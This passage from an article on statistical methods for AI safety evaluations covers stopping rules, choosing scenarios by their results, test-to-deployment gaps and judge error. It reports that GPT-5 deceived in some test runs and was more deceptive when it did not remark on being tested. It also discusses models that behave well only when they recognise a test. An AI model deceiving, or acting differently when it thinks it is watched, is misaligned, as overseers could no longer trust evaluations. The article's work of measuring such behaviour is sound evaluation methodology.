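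None of those tests involved a rate below about 5%, where a narrow interval can be misleading. Pilditch therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%, which delays stopping. In a simulation with an actual rate of 0.65%, testing without this safeguard stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With the safeguard, testing continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. But the simulation applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%. The software's default threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it. The safeguard applies only to estimates near zero, so evaluators need to score misbehavior as 1 and clean runs as 0.

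Pilditch describes the width as a target for precision, not a guarantee of accuracy. In separate simulations, the underlying model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The rule can save money when measuring common behaviors, but a fixed sample or a planned sequential test is safer for showing that a rate is low.

### Choosing scenarios by their results

Picking the worst of many scenarios has a similar effect. If 20 scenarios are run 50 times each and all have a true rate of 4%, the worst will show a rate of about 10% on average. In 63% of such evaluations, its 95% Wilson interval lies entirely above 4%. The usual remedy is to run that scenario again and report only the new runs.

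New runs don't help if researchers adjusted the scenario until the model misbehaved, because the model's rate really is high in that scenario, though only there. Small changes to a prompt can change the rate a lot. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research reported that GPT-5 behaved deceptively in 3.4% of runs of one test when told its goal, and in 21% when told that nothing else mattered. Summerfield and colleagues criticize a study whose prompt used the same phrase. A team that tries several wordings should report how many it tried and the rate for each.

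Selection can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI built one set of tests in its GPT-5.6 system card around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If an old model failed some of those cases by bad luck, it would do better on a second attempt. A new model that is just as prone to failure would also do better than the old model's first attempt, and would wrongly look like an improvement. The comparison is fair only if both models' results come from new runs.

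### From the test to deployment

A limit on the misbehavior rate in a test applies only to the mix of situations in that test. According to Kaur, a conclusion about deployment also requires that the test inputs represent those in real use and that good behavior extend beyond the examples tested. A confidence interval doesn't show that either condition holds, so evaluators need an assumption that links the test to deployment.

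Some assumptions about how the test relates to deployment give a usable bound on the deployment rate. If no kind of situation is more than three times as common in deployment as in the test, and the model behaves the same way in both, the deployment rate is at most three times the test rate. If 5% of deployment consists of situations unlike anything in the test, the model could misbehave in all of them. An upper limit of 1% on the test rate then allows a deployment rate of up to about 6%, even if the other 95% of deployment matches the test.

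OpenAI has tried to make the test resemble deployment. For both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, it took recent user conversations with the previous model and removed identifying details. For GPT-5.5, it then had the new model rewrite the final reply and labeled the results automatically. This is much closer to ordinary use than a handwritten scenario, but it assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. The old model also wrote the earlier replies, so the method can't show where a long task would lead if the new model handled it from the start. Because the rates are low, errors by the automatic judge also matter a great deal.

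A model that recognizes tests widens the gap between its test and deployment rates. Apollo Research found that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded, and AEI notes that the model was more prone to deception when it didn't remark on being tested. If a model recognizes a share s of test runs and always behaves well in those, the measured rate is only 1 − s times its rate in the other runs. If s is 90%, an upper limit of 1% on the test rate is consistent with a deployment rate of 10%. If s is 100%, the test sets no limit on the deployment rate. Nobody knows s exactly, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. The bias could also go the other way, if a model misbehaves more in tests because it thinks nothing is real.

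More tests of the same sort don't solve this. As Kaur points out, if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects an evaluation, all the results depend on that strategy. Passing ten recognizable tests may then be little better evidence than passing one.

### Does a precise interval mislead?

Reporting an interval might make these problems worse. If a team runs one contrived scenario 5,000 times and the model misbehaves in 600 runs, the team can report a rate of 12% with an interval of 11.1% to 12.9%. Readers may take the narrow range as a sign that the whole study is precise, though the rate in that scenario may be a poor guide to the rate in normal use.

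That danger is real, but leaving out the interval doesn't remove any of the errors, because a bare "12%" comes from the same scenario and the same judge. Arawjo accepts that critics may dispute particular statistical methods but considers it far riskier to have no estimate of uncertainty. It is better to include the interval and state what it covers, as in "for this scenario, assuming the judge is correct".

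The objection is stronger as a point about how teams spend their money. For the judge that reports 2.9% when the true rate is 1%, increasing the runs from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the standard error by two thirds. But the typical total error, which includes the judge's bias, falls only from 1.95 percentage points to 1.89. Reading the 29 transcripts flagged in the first 1,000 runs would remove most of that error.
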